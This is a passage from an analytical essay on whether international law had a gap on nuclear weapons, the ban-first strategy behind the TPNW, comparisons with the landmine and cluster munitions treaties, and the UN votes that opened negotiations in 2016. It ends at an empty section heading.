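Canada and the Netherlands challenged the other claim, about the missing prohibition, in papers for a UN working group in April 2016. HuffPost's *Nukes, Gaps, and International Law* (2016) reports on both papers. Canada said that the absence of a law is not in itself a gap. It argued that a true gap exists only where a missing rule keeps states from dealing with something inherently illegal, and that neither the use nor the possession of nuclear weapons was illegal under customary law. The Netherlands quoted a 1986 International Court of Justice judgment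 holding that general international law does not limit how heavily a state may arm itself.

As the HuffPost article observes, this position concedes the campaigners' factual point. Both camps agreed that no general prohibition existed, but they differed over whether there should be one. The NPT's drafters had deliberately left the five nuclear-weapon states free to keep their weapons. The word "gap" was persuasive because it made the missing rule sound like an oversight.

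### Was any realistic use already illegal?

If Burroughs and Weiss were right about the law of armed conflict, a ban on use would add only clarity. Nystuen and Egeland tested this rule by rule. The rule of distinction forbids weapons whose effects an attacker cannot confine to military targets, which would rule out an attack like the one on Hiroshima. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. The ban on unnecessary suffering, which protects combatants, requires asking whether a less destructive weapon could achieve the military aim. Another rule forbids widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, but France and the United Kingdom have entered reservations about applying it to nuclear weapons.

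Schwebel's submarine example shows how these rules work together. A nuclear strike on the submarine in mid-ocean might harm no civilians and so satisfy the rule of distinction, but still be unlawful if a conventional weapon could sink it with less suffering. Nystuen and Egeland conclude that the rules forbid almost every conceivable use of nuclear weapons. They say "almost" because a lawyer could still argue that a strike was lawful if it caused limited civilian harm and no alternative weapon was available.

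Critics thought even this went too far. Anderson (2016), in *Limited and Lawful Hammers*, denied that "any use" of nuclear weapons would be catastrophic, because the phrase covers every potential use, including small ones. In reply, Arms Control Law's *Yes, There's a Legal Gap on Nuclear Weapons Use* (2016) agreed with Nystuen and Egeland that a gap remained, but considered it small. The examples of lawful use are few and remote. Just Security's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and its Limited Impact*, written in the months before the ban treaty took effect, gives as possible targets a tank formation in an isolated desert and an enemy submarine fleet in mid-ocean.

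Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on broader threats than strikes on isolated military targets, such as tanks in a desert. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a use of force is illegal, threatening it is illegal too, so a strict reading would make much of deterrence unlawful. But the judges expressly declined to rule on deterrence as a policy. The law of armed conflict governs how states fight, so even if every use of nuclear weapons were illegal, a state could build, own and modernise them without breaking that law.

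Nystuen and Egeland seem right to conclude that there was a legal gap. They accept that Article VI obliges states to disarm and that there may well be a compliance gap too. But an obligation to disarm is not a prohibition. They concede that Tony Blair was legally accurate when he said, as prime minister, that the NPT gave Britain the right to possess nuclear weapons. No British government could accurately have said the same about nerve gas after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention.

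### What the ban treaty changed

The TPNW supplied the missing prohibition, but a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. De Champchesnel (2021) notes in *The TPNW enters into force* that all the treaty's members had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when they joined the NPT. They did take on new duties, such as not helping anyone else with prohibited activities, though members of regional zones had already accepted many of these. The treaty itself changed nothing for the states that own nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's, so it filled the gap only for states that were already under the most restrictions.

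The TPNW did less to carry out Article VI. Global Issues' *Building Blocks for Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2020) describes it as a framework for eliminating arsenals without the detailed provisions. The treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) leaves the parties to designate an authority to negotiate and verify elimination. Austria claimed more for the treaty at the 2026 NPT review conference, saying that it "gives legal substance to Article VI". South Africa, speaking for the treaty's members and signatories in 2025, called the prohibition a necessary and effective measure. That is defensible as a description of a step towards disarmament, but in 1996 the Court read Article VI as requiring disarmament itself.

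A treaty rule can also bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary law. In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice set out the conditions. The rule must be suitable as a general norm, and states outside the treaty must follow it too, in the belief that the law requires it. Their practice, including that of the states whose interests are "specially affected", must be extensive and virtually uniform. *New Hope for Nuclear Disarmament or Much Ado About Nothing* (2017) suggested that the ban treaty might meet these conditions if ratification became nearly universal, which has not happened.

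According to Just Security, the Court's reason for finding no such custom in 1996 still holds, because the nuclear-armed states have kept their weapons and repeatedly announced that they might use them. The article also argues that a treaty could not allow states to possess a weapon that was illegal to use. This argument is weaker, because governments lawfully kept large stocks of gas for decades after the 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited its use in war.

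Chatham House, the London policy institute, distinguishes two ways that objecting states can affect a customary rule. If specially affected states reject the rule, it may never form. If it does form, a persistent objector is exempt, provided that it objected while the rule was forming and has kept objecting since. Chatham House sees a strong argument that nuclear-armed states and their allies are specially affected by a nuclear ban. States that would suffer fallout or famine from other countries' wars could claim to be specially affected too, but that would not cancel the nuclear powers' objections. Just Security thinks so many important states object that their opposition prevents a rule from forming, rather than just exempting them from it.

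NATO's objections have been deliberate. In 2017 and 2020, the allies declared that they would not accept any argument that the treaty reflects customary law or contributes to its development. They rejected this again in the 2021 communiqué, reproduced in *The NATO Brussels Communiqué* (Grant, 2021). Chatham House finds such detailed legal language unusual for the alliance and thinks repeating it periodically would help preserve the exemption. The nuclear powers' denial that the treaty has any wider legal effect looks well founded for now, at least on customary law, although Global Issues calls it implausible.

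The treaty's preamble helps explain NATO's concern. It states that "any use" of nuclear weapons would violate the law of armed conflict, whereas the Court had said only that use would "generally" do so and had left open the case of extreme self-defence. Because that law already binds every state, the statement is also a claim about the obligations of states outside the treaty. It cannot bind them by itself, but it records how the treaty's members interpret rules that every state has accepted, and a future court could take that interpretation into account.

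Persistent objection does not exempt a state from a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that no state may opt out, such as the prohibition of genocide. *The TPNW Conference of Parties* (2020) raises the possibility that such a norm could emerge against nuclear weapons. But a peremptory norm requires acceptance by the international community of states as a whole, so it is even harder to establish than ordinary custom while nuclear-armed states and their allies reject the ban.

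## Why ban nuclear weapons before eliminating them?

Campaigners wanted to fill the legal gap with a ban that came before disarmament. Outlawing nuclear weapons was an old idea, which the United States had included in the Baruch Plan, its 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy. *A Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that pursuing prohibition separately from elimination was new. States would outlaw the weapons first, to create the conditions for eliminating them.

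The British campaign group Article 36 set out the strategy in *Banning nuclear weapons without the nuclear armed states* (October 2013). The nuclear-armed states could not block a treaty that did not need them, though the group conceded that a treaty without them seems pointless at first. It expected a ban to make nuclear use less likely, discourage other states from acquiring the weapons and add to the pressure for disarmament, but did not promise that a ban would bring about elimination.

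### The routes compared

Diplomats discussed the alternatives in two UN working groups in Geneva, in 2013 and 2016. Ireland and Switzerland did not include a simple ban among the four options they listed for the first group, but by April 2014 the New Agenda Coalition, a group of states that press for disarmament, had included one in a similar list. By 2016 everyone accepted that a world without nuclear weapons would eventually need a prohibition, according to UNIDIR's *Taking Forward Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament Negotiations* (2016). Governments mainly disagreed about whether the prohibition should come before, during or after elimination.

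| Route | Who must take part | What inspectors must verify | How soon states could conclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons convention | In practice, all nuclear-armed states | The destruction of every arsenal, and that nobody builds new weapons | Only when the nuclear-armed states agree to negotiate; elimination then follows a timetable |
| Simple ban | Any group of willing states | Nothing new until a nuclear-armed state joins | Talks could start in 2017 |
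| Framework agreement | At least some nuclear-armed states, if it is to be useful | Whatever each later protocol requires | A general agreement first, protocols over the following years, perhaps with no deadline |
| Step-by-step approach | Different states for each step; the United States and Russia for the largest cuts | Each step separately: tests, fissile material, warheads | Individual steps at any time; prohibition last |

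The nuclear weapons convention was the most complete route to elimination and the easiest to block. Burroughs suggested avoiding a veto by letting the convention enter into force without every nuclear-armed state and delaying the deepest cuts until all of them were bound. That would have protected the first states to disarm, but at least one nuclear-armed state would still have had to join. Costa Rica and Malaysia, which had promoted the convention for years and submitted the model text again in 2016, accepted a ban without the nuclear-armed states as a worthwhile step.

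Sweden favoured a framework agreement like the UN climate convention, in which states accept general commitments and add detailed protocols later. PNND, a network of parliamentarians working on disarmament, reported from the talks that Sweden thought this could satisfy both camps because each country could ratify the measures in the order that suited it. One proposal was to begin with a protocol against using nuclear weapons. Burroughs saw little sense in a framework without at least some nuclear-armed states, and none of the nine attended the 2016 group.

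Brazil proposed a hybrid that would ban nuclear weapons immediately and add protocols on declarations, verification and destruction later. This would keep the speed of a simple ban and give nuclear-armed states a way to join later. Burroughs doubted that these states would ever join a treaty they had not helped to negotiate.

In May 2016, nine states from nuclear-weapon-free zones (ten by UNIDIR's count), including Mexico, Brazil and Indonesia, proposed a conference the next year to negotiate a prohibition. Under their proposal, working paper 34, the conference would be open to every state but could go ahead without any particular state's participation. Supporters of a ban told the working group that it was the most viable option for immediate action because negotiations could start, and the treaty could enter into force, without universal support. The United Nations' *Report of the Open-ended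 Working Group taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2016) records this argument and also describes the ban as an "interim or partial step". Supporters chose the ban largely because it was the only option they could complete themselves.

### How a ban was supposed to lead to disarmament

Advocates expected a ban to increase the stigma on nuclear weapons. This stigma would put pressure on the nuclear powers' allies and on investors, which would start domestic debates and eventually lead governments to change their policies and disarm.

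The step from prohibition to stigma has the most developed theory behind it. Ritchie (2016), in *Pathways to nuclear disarmament*, a paper for the Geneva working group, distinguishes the value of nuclear weapons from their legitimacy. Only the owners can decide how much they value their weapons, so a policy of reducing that value leaves disarmament in their hands. Legitimacy depends on what other states accept, and those states can withdraw their acceptance. Ritchie says that legitimacy rests on legal validity, rules that people consider justified, consent, and equal treatment. A ban would challenge all four by denying that the weapons are legal, judging them by the harm they do instead of the security they provide, recording the signatories' refusal to consent, and setting the same rules for every state, unlike the NPT.

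Article 36 pointed to Syria, where all sides had denied using chemical weapons. The denials suggest a strong stigma, since nobody wanted to defend the attacks, but the attacks still happened. Syria agreed to give up its chemical arsenal in September 2013 only after the United States had threatened air strikes. Ritchie himself says that stigma is neither automatic nor assured, and that it cannot prevent a forbidden act while the means remain available.

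The ban was also expected to affect umbrella states and military cooperation. Article 36 wanted it to cover assistance, so that a nuclear-armed state could not move its weapons through a member's territory or bring them into its ports. A country that joined could no longer help an ally plan nuclear strikes. It might have to change its role in the alliance or, as Burroughs noted, leave it. These restrictions would bind only the states that joined, and an umbrella state that stayed out would feel political pressure at most. Some participants in Geneva objected that a ban without any of these states would have little or no effect on nuclear policy, and might even relieve them of pressure to take smaller steps.

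Article 36 hoped that the ban on assistance would extend to financing, which would put pressure on investors too. It cited a 2013 survey by the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi and ICAN, which found 298 financial institutions with investments in 27 companies involved in producing nuclear weapons. Many were in countries without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, Japan and Switzerland, which could regulate them. The survey put the investments at more than 314 billion dollars, but that figure covers the companies as a whole, and large defence companies also make airliners, satellites and conventional arms. The survey also acknowledged that taxpayers in the nuclear-armed countries pay most of the cost of the arsenals. A government that wants a new missile can pay its contractor more if private capital becomes expensive, so divestment seems more likely to embarrass a company than to stop a programme.

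Governments outside the treaty would have to explain to their own citizens why they had not joined. Members would meet regularly, and campaigners could raise the question at each meeting. The burden of proof would shift from those who wanted to give up nuclear weapons to those who wanted to keep them. Such pressure is plausible in Britain or the Netherlands, where parliaments vote on defence budgets and activists can organise, but much less so in Russia, China or North Korea. If it works only in democracies, the ban could weaken one side's deterrent without affecting the other's, which would give the democracies a reason to resist it.

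Article 36 thought that even powerful states outside a treaty come under informal pressure to follow its rules, and that membership grows as norms take hold. It quoted another campaign group, which noted that China and France stayed out of the NPT for many years before joining. But both joined in 1992 as recognised nuclear-weapon states and gave up no warheads. Their example shows that great powers may join a treaty late if it accommodates them, but the ban was designed not to accommodate nuclear powers.

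The final step, from changed policy to elimination, is the weakest. Thomas Nash of Article 36 said that history shows that banning a weapon precedes its elimination and can help bring it about, Pressenza reported. But the order was reversed for American biological weapons. Nuclear-armed states also fear each other's arsenals, so a government might come to regard its own weapons as shameful and still keep them. To overcome this, rivals would have to negotiate reductions and let inspectors check them, which a simple ban left for later.

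The less ambitious arguments for a ban do not depend on nuclear-armed states disarming. A ban could reinforce the existing reluctance to use nuclear weapons, or make it harder for another country to justify acquiring them. In a report with Reaching Critical Will, Article 36 (2014) expected a ban to have practical as well as normative effects even if no nuclear-armed state took part.

### What happened with landmines and cluster munitions

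Campaigners based their confidence partly on the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Article 36 cited a study of that treaty by the political scientists Adam Bower and Richard Price, which it summarised as showing that rigorous treaties can generate widely respected norms even when some states do not join. Bower developed the theory in his 2017 book *Norms Without the Great Powers*, which examines the landmine treaty and the International Criminal Court. A treaty gives its members a common standard, which they repeat and defend whenever they meet. Outsiders that care about their standing have to justify themselves by that standard, and some begin to follow it without accepting a legal duty to do so.

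Countries outside the landmine treaty did change their behaviour. More than fifty countries had once made antipersonnel mines, but the number fell to about a dozen, and the legal trade almost disappeared. In 2014 the United States said that it would follow the treaty's main rules everywhere except on the Korean peninsula. These changes were not all due to the treaty. Washington had stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and the campaign for a ban had probably influenced some governments before there was a treaty to sign. American policy also proved easy to reverse. Donald Trump lifted the restrictions in 2020, and Joe Biden restored them in 2022 but then approved a shipment of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in November 2024.

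The record on cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area, is similar but weaker. More than a hundred states joined the 2008 convention against them, again without the United States, Russia or China. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, after orders fell and investors came under pressure. This is close to what Article 36 hoped for with nuclear weapons. But Russia has used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine has also used them, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

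Nuclear weapons are harder for governments to give up than antipersonnel mines, which armies could do without fairly easily. In 1996 the ICRC published a military review of 26 conflicts that found little evidence that the mines had decided any of them, and commanders had substitutes such as sensors, artillery and anti-vehicle mines. Governments that rely on nuclear deterrence believe that it prevents invasion or national destruction, and they see no substitute. Stigma makes a weapon politically harder to keep, but a state will accept severe political damage to keep one it thinks it needs to survive. These governments are likely to act on that belief even if deterrence works less well than they think.

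The earlier treaties also had many members that had once owned the banned weapons. Britain, France and Germany joined both, and members of the landmine treaty destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The great powers that stayed out therefore faced states that had given up the weapon, including close military allies that could say from experience that they were managing without it. Among the countries that had built nuclear weapons, only South Africa could say the same in support of a nuclear ban.

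Mines and cluster munitions injured people every year, so a government could respond to stigma by using fewer of them. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. States with nuclear weapons rely on the threat to use them, and they can keep making that threat without creating new victims for campaigners to point to.

Considine (2019), in *Contests of legitimacy and value*, argues that the legitimacy nuclear weapons already have is a further obstacle. The NPT gives five countries a special status as nuclear-weapon states, which no treaty did for landmines, and many people still associate nuclear weapons with international rank. Considine concludes that the ban's supporters would have to challenge these beliefs and institutions more strongly than they had been willing to. That was awkward for them because they presented the ban as a way of carrying out the NPT.

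### The European withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia and belong to NATO. They argued that the military threat had grown since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that they needed every useful means of defending their land borders. Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention, in March 2025. Ukraine said in 2025 that it was suspending the landmine treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and does not let a withdrawal take effect during a war.

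A defender of the theory can point out that well over 150 states stayed in the landmine treaty. The five that left gave the required notice, explained their reasons in public and promised to follow the law of armed conflict. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay. Espen Barth Eide, who had hosted the Oslo conference and was again Norway's foreign minister, warned that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma and make it easier for others to use mines.

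Even so, the withdrawals weaken the case for the ban-first approach. The five states had accepted the prohibition for years, Estonia and Lithuania for two decades, and they left because they thought it exposed them to Russia, which had never joined. They are also umbrella states, the group a nuclear ban was supposed to influence before the nuclear powers themselves. If stigma could not keep them from reconsidering a weapon of modest military value, it is hard to see how it would persuade them to give up American nuclear protection under the same threat.

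### The case for going step by step

Australia, Germany, Japan and other American allies defended what they now called the progressive approach. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents to the open-ended working group on nuclear disarmament 2016* (2016) lists 18 sponsors for their main paper, and the working group's report records that 24 states favoured the approach. The allies started from a premise the whole working group accepted, that involving every state with nuclear weapons offered the best chance of eliminating them.

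The approach, as the United Nations report describes it, aims first for a "minimization point", at which very few warheads remain and states trust the inspections. States would negotiate the final prohibition only after reaching that point. There is good reason for this caution, because ten hidden warheads make little difference when two countries have thousands each, but could give their owner enormous power if everyone else has none. The last reductions therefore need much better verification than the first, and nobody has yet built a system that could provide it.

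Partial steps have also produced the largest cuts so far. In 1991 and 1992 American and Russian leaders announced reciprocal reductions in short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. Ritchie cites estimates that the American stock fell from about 9,150 in 1991 to around 500, and the Russian one from about 18,900 to around 2,000, with several thousand more awaiting dismantlement. He calls the cuts very important but attributes them to changed political, financial and technical conditions, and says both countries kept their commitment to deterrence. Supporters of partial steps could accept all of this, since they also think arsenals shrink when conditions change.

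Opponents accused these governments of doing nothing, and UNIDIR thought they had struggled to dispel the suspicion that theirs was a "status quo option". The governments replied that their building blocks were parallel measures, so one blocked negotiation need not hold up the rest, and that states had already committed to many of the measures by consensus. They also blamed particular governments, not the method, for the lack of progress: Pakistan had blocked talks on fissile material, the US Senate had rejected the test ban in 1999, and Russia had not taken up Barack Obama's 2013 offer to cut deployed strategic warheads by up to a third. They argued that a ban would change none of those decisions, and that if Pakistan would not even discuss ending the production of bomb material, a ban adopted by states such as Mexico and Austria would not persuade it to give up its bombs.

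That last reply is strong, and the ban's supporters never really answered it. They had a better answer to the claim that states must choose between the two approaches. UNIDIR and Ritchie both said that a ban could coexist with partial steps. Most non-nuclear states could do little more to advance those steps anyway, since they could not ratify the test ban for the United States or cut Russia's warheads. Asking them to wait therefore required nothing of the nuclear-armed states and set no date for the wait to end. Austria suspected that this was the purpose, and told the working group that supporters of the step-by-step approach mainly wanted to avoid any step that might undermine nuclear deterrence.

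Events since 2016 have made it harder to argue for patience. That year the progressive states listed eight legal measures, three of which would directly constrain nuclear arsenals. Two of these, the test ban and the fissile-material treaty, remain stalled. The third was to start talks on a successor to New START, which limited American and Russian strategic warheads. New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

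## How did the UN General Assembly open the negotiations?

Supporters of a ban had a majority but needed a forum that made decisions by vote. The Conference on Disarmament and the NPT's review conferences both worked by consensus, but in the UN General Assembly each member state has one vote and none has a veto.

In 2011 the General Assembly voted 158 to 2 to express frustration with the deadlock in Geneva and to consider other options for negotiating a fissile-material treaty, the United Nations reported, but no negotiations followed. Supporters of the ban moved more gradually, through two working groups and then a conference.

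### The two working groups

In December 2012 the Assembly set up an open-ended working group, which any member state could join, to develop proposals for nuclear disarmament negotiations. It met in Geneva in 2013, chaired by Manuel Dengo of Costa Rica, but the five nuclear-weapon states did not attend. The group agreed on its report by consensus, which was possible because the report listed ideas without choosing between them.

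The idea for the second group came from the failed NPT review conference of 2015, whose draft final document had proposed a working group that would decide by consensus. According to Rauf, in *Initiatives and multilateral treaties on nuclear disarmament, non-proliferation and arms control*, 22 countries associated with the humanitarian initiative sponsored a resolution that autumn for a group without the consensus requirement. They made it a subsidiary body of the General Assembly, so the Assembly's rules applied and a simple majority could settle a dispute. The five nuclear-weapon states had said they might accept a suitable group if it worked by consensus. They voted against this one, but the Assembly adopted resolution 70/33 on 7 December 2015 by 138 votes to 12, with 34 abstentions.

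Under the resolution, the group was to discuss the "concrete effective legal measures, legal provisions and norms" needed for a world without nuclear weapons, along with more modest matters such as transparency and reducing the risk of accidents. The group had no authority to negotiate. It met in February, May and August 2016 under Thani Thongphakdi of Thailand, who summarised the debate in a series of drafts. By late July his draft report recorded that a majority of states wanted a conference in 2017 to negotiate a prohibition.

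On 19 August, the last day, delegates understood that they could accept an amended version of this report without a vote. Australia then demanded a vote. Guatemala responded by proposing that the group itself clearly recommend negotiations, and a majority agreed. The group adopted the stronger report by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions. Some accounts call this a recorded vote, but Rauf describes it as non-recorded, meaning there is a count but no official list of how each state voted.

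Australia presumably wanted to show that the report did not have everyone's support. It succeeded, but the opponents ended up with a text that adopted the majority's view instead of only describing it. Rauf puts the number of supporters at 107 or more, including members of the African, Latin American and Southeast Asian groups, but only 68 states voted yes. Many of the rest were probably absent.

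### The votes of October and December 2016

The proposal went next to the First Committee, where all UN members consider disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly votes on them. Austria introduced the draft, known as L.41, and said that 57 countries had co-sponsored it. On 27 October the committee approved it by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 71/258 on 23 December, by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions.

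The UN General Assembly (2016) record of the October meeting and the UN's voting record for December show that the nuclear-armed states did not vote as a bloc.

| State | First Committee, 27 October | Full Assembly, 23 December |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, United Kingdom, France, Israel | Against | Against |
| China, India, Pakistan | Abstained | Abstained |
| North Korea | In favour | Did not vote |

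(A UN press summary of the October meeting reports that China's delegate said he had voted against. The official record has China abstaining.)

North Korea's vote for L.41 is hard to read as support for a ban. At the same meeting, its delegate boasted of the country's two nuclear tests that year and called it "a full-fledged nuclear-weapon State", according to the United Nations' *First Committee Sends 22 Texts to General Assembly*. North Korea also cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the test-ban treaty. Its yes vote on L.41 committed it to nothing, since the resolution did not require any country to attend the conference, and North Korea did not attend.

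Every NATO member voted no in October except the Netherlands, which abstained. Australia, Japan and South Korea also voted no, as did Norway, which had hosted the first humanitarian conference three years earlier under a different government. Among the states that voted yes, Sweden denied that there was any legal gap, and Colombia insisted that initiatives for total elimination must include verification.

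The yes vote was smaller in December largely because about twenty states that had voted yes in October cast no vote. Apart from North Korea, there is little sign that any of them had changed its mind. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote First Committee 2016* (2016) lists several of them, including Samoa and Zambia, among the draft's lead sponsors. The Assembly had put off the vote because of the draft's budget implications, and held it two days before Christmas in a session that ran into the night.

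The number of votes against fell because Albania, Estonia and Italy switched from no to yes. Italy's switch was almost certainly a mistake. In the next vote that evening, only Italy and Pakistan opposed a resolution on a fissile-material treaty, which Italy had not opposed in October. Its delegate may have mixed up the two drafts. Albania and Estonia may also have voted yes by mistake, since neither took part in the negotiations.

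### What the mandate said

In resolution 71/258, the Assembly decided to convene a conference in 2017 to negotiate "a legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons ...". Elimination was the purpose of the ban, but the conference did not have to work out how states would achieve it. According to the preamble, destroying the weapons irreversibly and verifiably would need additional measures. The Assembly therefore wrote the ban-first approach into the mandate, and a delegation that wanted a full nuclear weapons convention would be asking for more than the resolution required.

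The resolution also included assurances for states worried about older institutions. Any new measures should "complement and strengthen" the existing regime, including the NPT. The Assembly reaffirmed the role of the Conference on Disarmament, though it noted that two decades of UN disarmament negotiations had produced no concrete outcome.

The conference was to meet in New York from 27 to 31 March and from 15 June to 7 July, after a one-day session to organise its work. States were to use their "best endeavours" to finish as soon as possible. If they failed, the Assembly would review their progress in the autumn and decide what to do next.

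The most important provision was that the conference would work under the Assembly's rules "unless otherwise agreed by the conference". Those rules allow votes, so no delegation could insist on consensus, though delegates could still seek it and mostly did. Switzerland, which abstained, had wanted rules that reflected a willingness to seek general agreement, and Japan regretted that supporters had ignored its position on consensus.

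The conference needed a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting to decide matters of substance, which is also the default for treaty conferences under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Abstentions do not count as votes. If the 123 states that supported the mandate in October also supported the final text, it would take 62 votes against the text to block it. The 38 opponents and 16 abstainers together had 54. By attending, they could have argued over the wording and perhaps split the majority, but they could not have blocked the text by themselves.

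The resolution also provided for the "participation and contribution" of international organisations and civil society. In practice, the Red Cross, campaigners and survivors could attend public meetings, submit papers and speak when the president invited them. They could not vote or take part in closed sessions. Campaigners still had a much larger role than at the Conference on Disarmament, where they could do little more than watch from the public gallery.

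### What the Assembly could not do

The Assembly can create a conference, give it a mandate and have the UN pay for it, but it cannot make disarmament law for its members. Article 11 of the UN Charter, which the resolution cites, lets the Assembly consider disarmament and make recommendations. So the Assembly only "encourages" all member states to take part, but "requests" the Secretary-General to provide the support the conference needs.

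Voting for the mandate to negotiate did not commit a state to joining the treaty. After negotiators adopted the text, which fixed the wording, each state still had to choose whether to sign and ratify it. Sweden voted for the conference, took part and voted for the treaty, but never joined it.

This makes voting on a treaty different from voting on a national law, which the losing side must obey. The states that lost the 2016 vote kept all their legal rights but could no longer prevent other states from writing a treaty.

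### The UN route and an independent one

The supporters could have negotiated outside the UN. Coalitions of willing governments had produced the landmine and cluster munitions treaties that way, after giving up on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a forum that works by consensus. In 1996 Canada invited other states to come back to Ottawa the next year and sign a landmine treaty. For both treaties, governments had to endorse a declaration of aims before they could negotiate as full participants. The hosts controlled the timetable, and a state that opposed a ban could not easily join the talks to weaken it.

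Above all, the UN offered legitimacy. Every member state was invited and could vote on the mandate, so it was hard to call the conference a private club. Many developing countries care about this kind of openness. On the day of the October vote, Cuba refused to support an international code of conduct on ballistic missiles, partly because other states had negotiated it outside the UN in a way Cuba considered opaque. Cuba also called L.41 probably the most relevant text before the committee.

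The UN also provided rooms, interpreters, documents and staff. As a rough guide to the cost, the UN General Assembly record includes an estimate for another project, an expert group on verification, of $201,000 for 15 days of meeting services in six languages and about $80,000 more for documents. Host governments and other donors had covered such costs in the landmine and cluster munition negotiations. All members pay into the UN's regular budget, so the United States, which contributes 22 per cent of it, helped fund a conference it boycotted.

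New York was also convenient for small countries, because nearly every government already has diplomats there. But the benefit for attendance is easy to exaggerate. The 2014 Vienna conference, held outside the UN, drew more states than the treaty negotiations did, though governments find it easier to attend a discussion than a negotiation.

The UN route had its own drawbacks. Supporters had to get the proposal through a working group, a committee, a budget review and the full Assembly, and opponents could lobby at each stage. Supporters also could not require participants to endorse a ban in advance. American allies had to take a public position in recorded votes before there was a text to consider. Governments that might have quietly sent observers to an independent meeting had by then publicly voted against holding negotiations.

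Thirty-eight states voted against the nuclear mandate, far more than opposed the resolutions on landmines and cluster munitions in the same committee session. The annual resolution on the landmine treaty passed by 161 votes to none, with 16 abstentions, and the one on cluster munitions passed by 134 to 2, with 40 abstentions. Most states outside those treaties abstained. The choice of forum can explain only a small part of the opposition to the nuclear mandate, since those 38 states would have objected to a nuclear ban wherever it was negotiated.

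The UN was probably a better choice than an independent process for negotiating a nuclear ban. An independent process is most useful when the organisers need to keep opponents from spoiling the text, but here the opponents mostly chose to stay away. It was more important for the supporters to answer the charge that a few small European and Latin American states were making rules for everyone, and working through the UN could help them do that.

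### Does voting drive away the states that matter?

Many of the states that voted no objected to negotiating without the nuclear-weapon states. Germany said such negotiations would be ineffective and divisive, Norway said they would have no real impact, and Iceland said the nuclear-weapon states were very unlikely to sign the result. France complained that the draft broke with the practice of consensus. These objections reflect a reasonable view of security treaties, because a majority of states does not necessarily have most of the world's military power, or even most of its people. With China and India abstaining, the 123 states in favour had less than half of the world's population.

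A consensus rule also forces negotiators to find wording that the most reluctant state can accept. When a two-thirds vote is enough, they have less reason to include provisions that a nuclear power would want, and that power has less reason to attend. The critics were also right about the outcome, since none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty.

It is much less clear that voting caused their absence. The five nuclear-weapon states had also boycotted the 2013 working group, which agreed on its report by consensus, and the Oslo conference, which took no decisions. Their main objection was to the ban itself (the next section gives their reasons). A consensus rule in 2017 might have persuaded some of them to attend, but mainly because it would have let them block the treaty.

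Powerful states can still join a treaty that was adopted by a vote. All five nuclear-weapon states signed the test-ban treaty after the Assembly voted to adopt it. They had spent more than two years negotiating the text and found most of it acceptable. Whether the main powers join a treaty seems to depend more on whether they helped write it than on how delegates adopted it.

The Assembly adopted a resolution on fissile material the same evening as the ban mandate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Concludes Main Part of Seventy-first Session* gives the vote as 158 to 2, with 9 abstentions. The resolution set up a preparatory group of 25 states to recommend, by consensus, elements of a treaty that the Conference on Disarmament would then negotiate. Six nuclear-armed states took part: the five nuclear-weapon states and India. The group agreed on a report in 2018, but the Conference has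 still not begun negotiations. None of those six states took part in the ban conference, which adopted its treaty less than seven months after the Assembly's vote.

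## Why did the nuclear-armed states stay away?

The nine absent states did not all have the same reasons for missing the 2017 conference, and some gave little explanation. The United States said the most, starting under Barack Obama. In 2016, Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported, a State Department spokesperson warned that pursuing a "polarizing and unverifiable ban treaty" could harm practical efforts that had already produced results.

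### The American paper to NATO

On 17 October 2016, ten days before the First Committee voted on the mandate, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper about the military effects of a ban. US officials wrote that negotiating such a treaty, or trying to delegitimise nuclear deterrence, was "fundamentally at odds with NATO's basic policies on deterrence". They urged allies and partners to vote no and "not to merely abstain", and to stay out of any negotiations that followed. The paper leaked, and ICAN quoted these passages in *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016).

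The officials had gone through the provisions that the Geneva working group listed as possible parts of a treaty, including bans on joining in nuclear war planning, training for nuclear missions, and letting ships or aircraft carry nuclear weapons through a member's territory. They warned that a treaty with such elements "could impact non-parties as well as parties", even before it entered into force. A reader commenting on Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016) quotes this line and connects it to the rule that a state which has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. An ally that signed might have to stop helping the United States, even though the United States would have no new duties.

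An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, describes a related political worry that a ban could add to pressure on European countries hosting American bombs to send them home, or not to replace the aircraft that carry them. It could also reopen quarrels within NATO about nuclear weapons while Russia was making nuclear threats.

The paper was compatible with the American claim that a ban without the nuclear-armed states would be meaningless, although ICAN thought the two contradicted each other. A treaty could leave every warhead where it was and still deprive the United States of the use of allied bases, ports and staff. The Dutch peace group PAX had a better answer in *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016), which pointed out that the working group had compiled every suggestion "without judgment" and that the purpose of negotiating was to change them.

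### The protest and the joint statement

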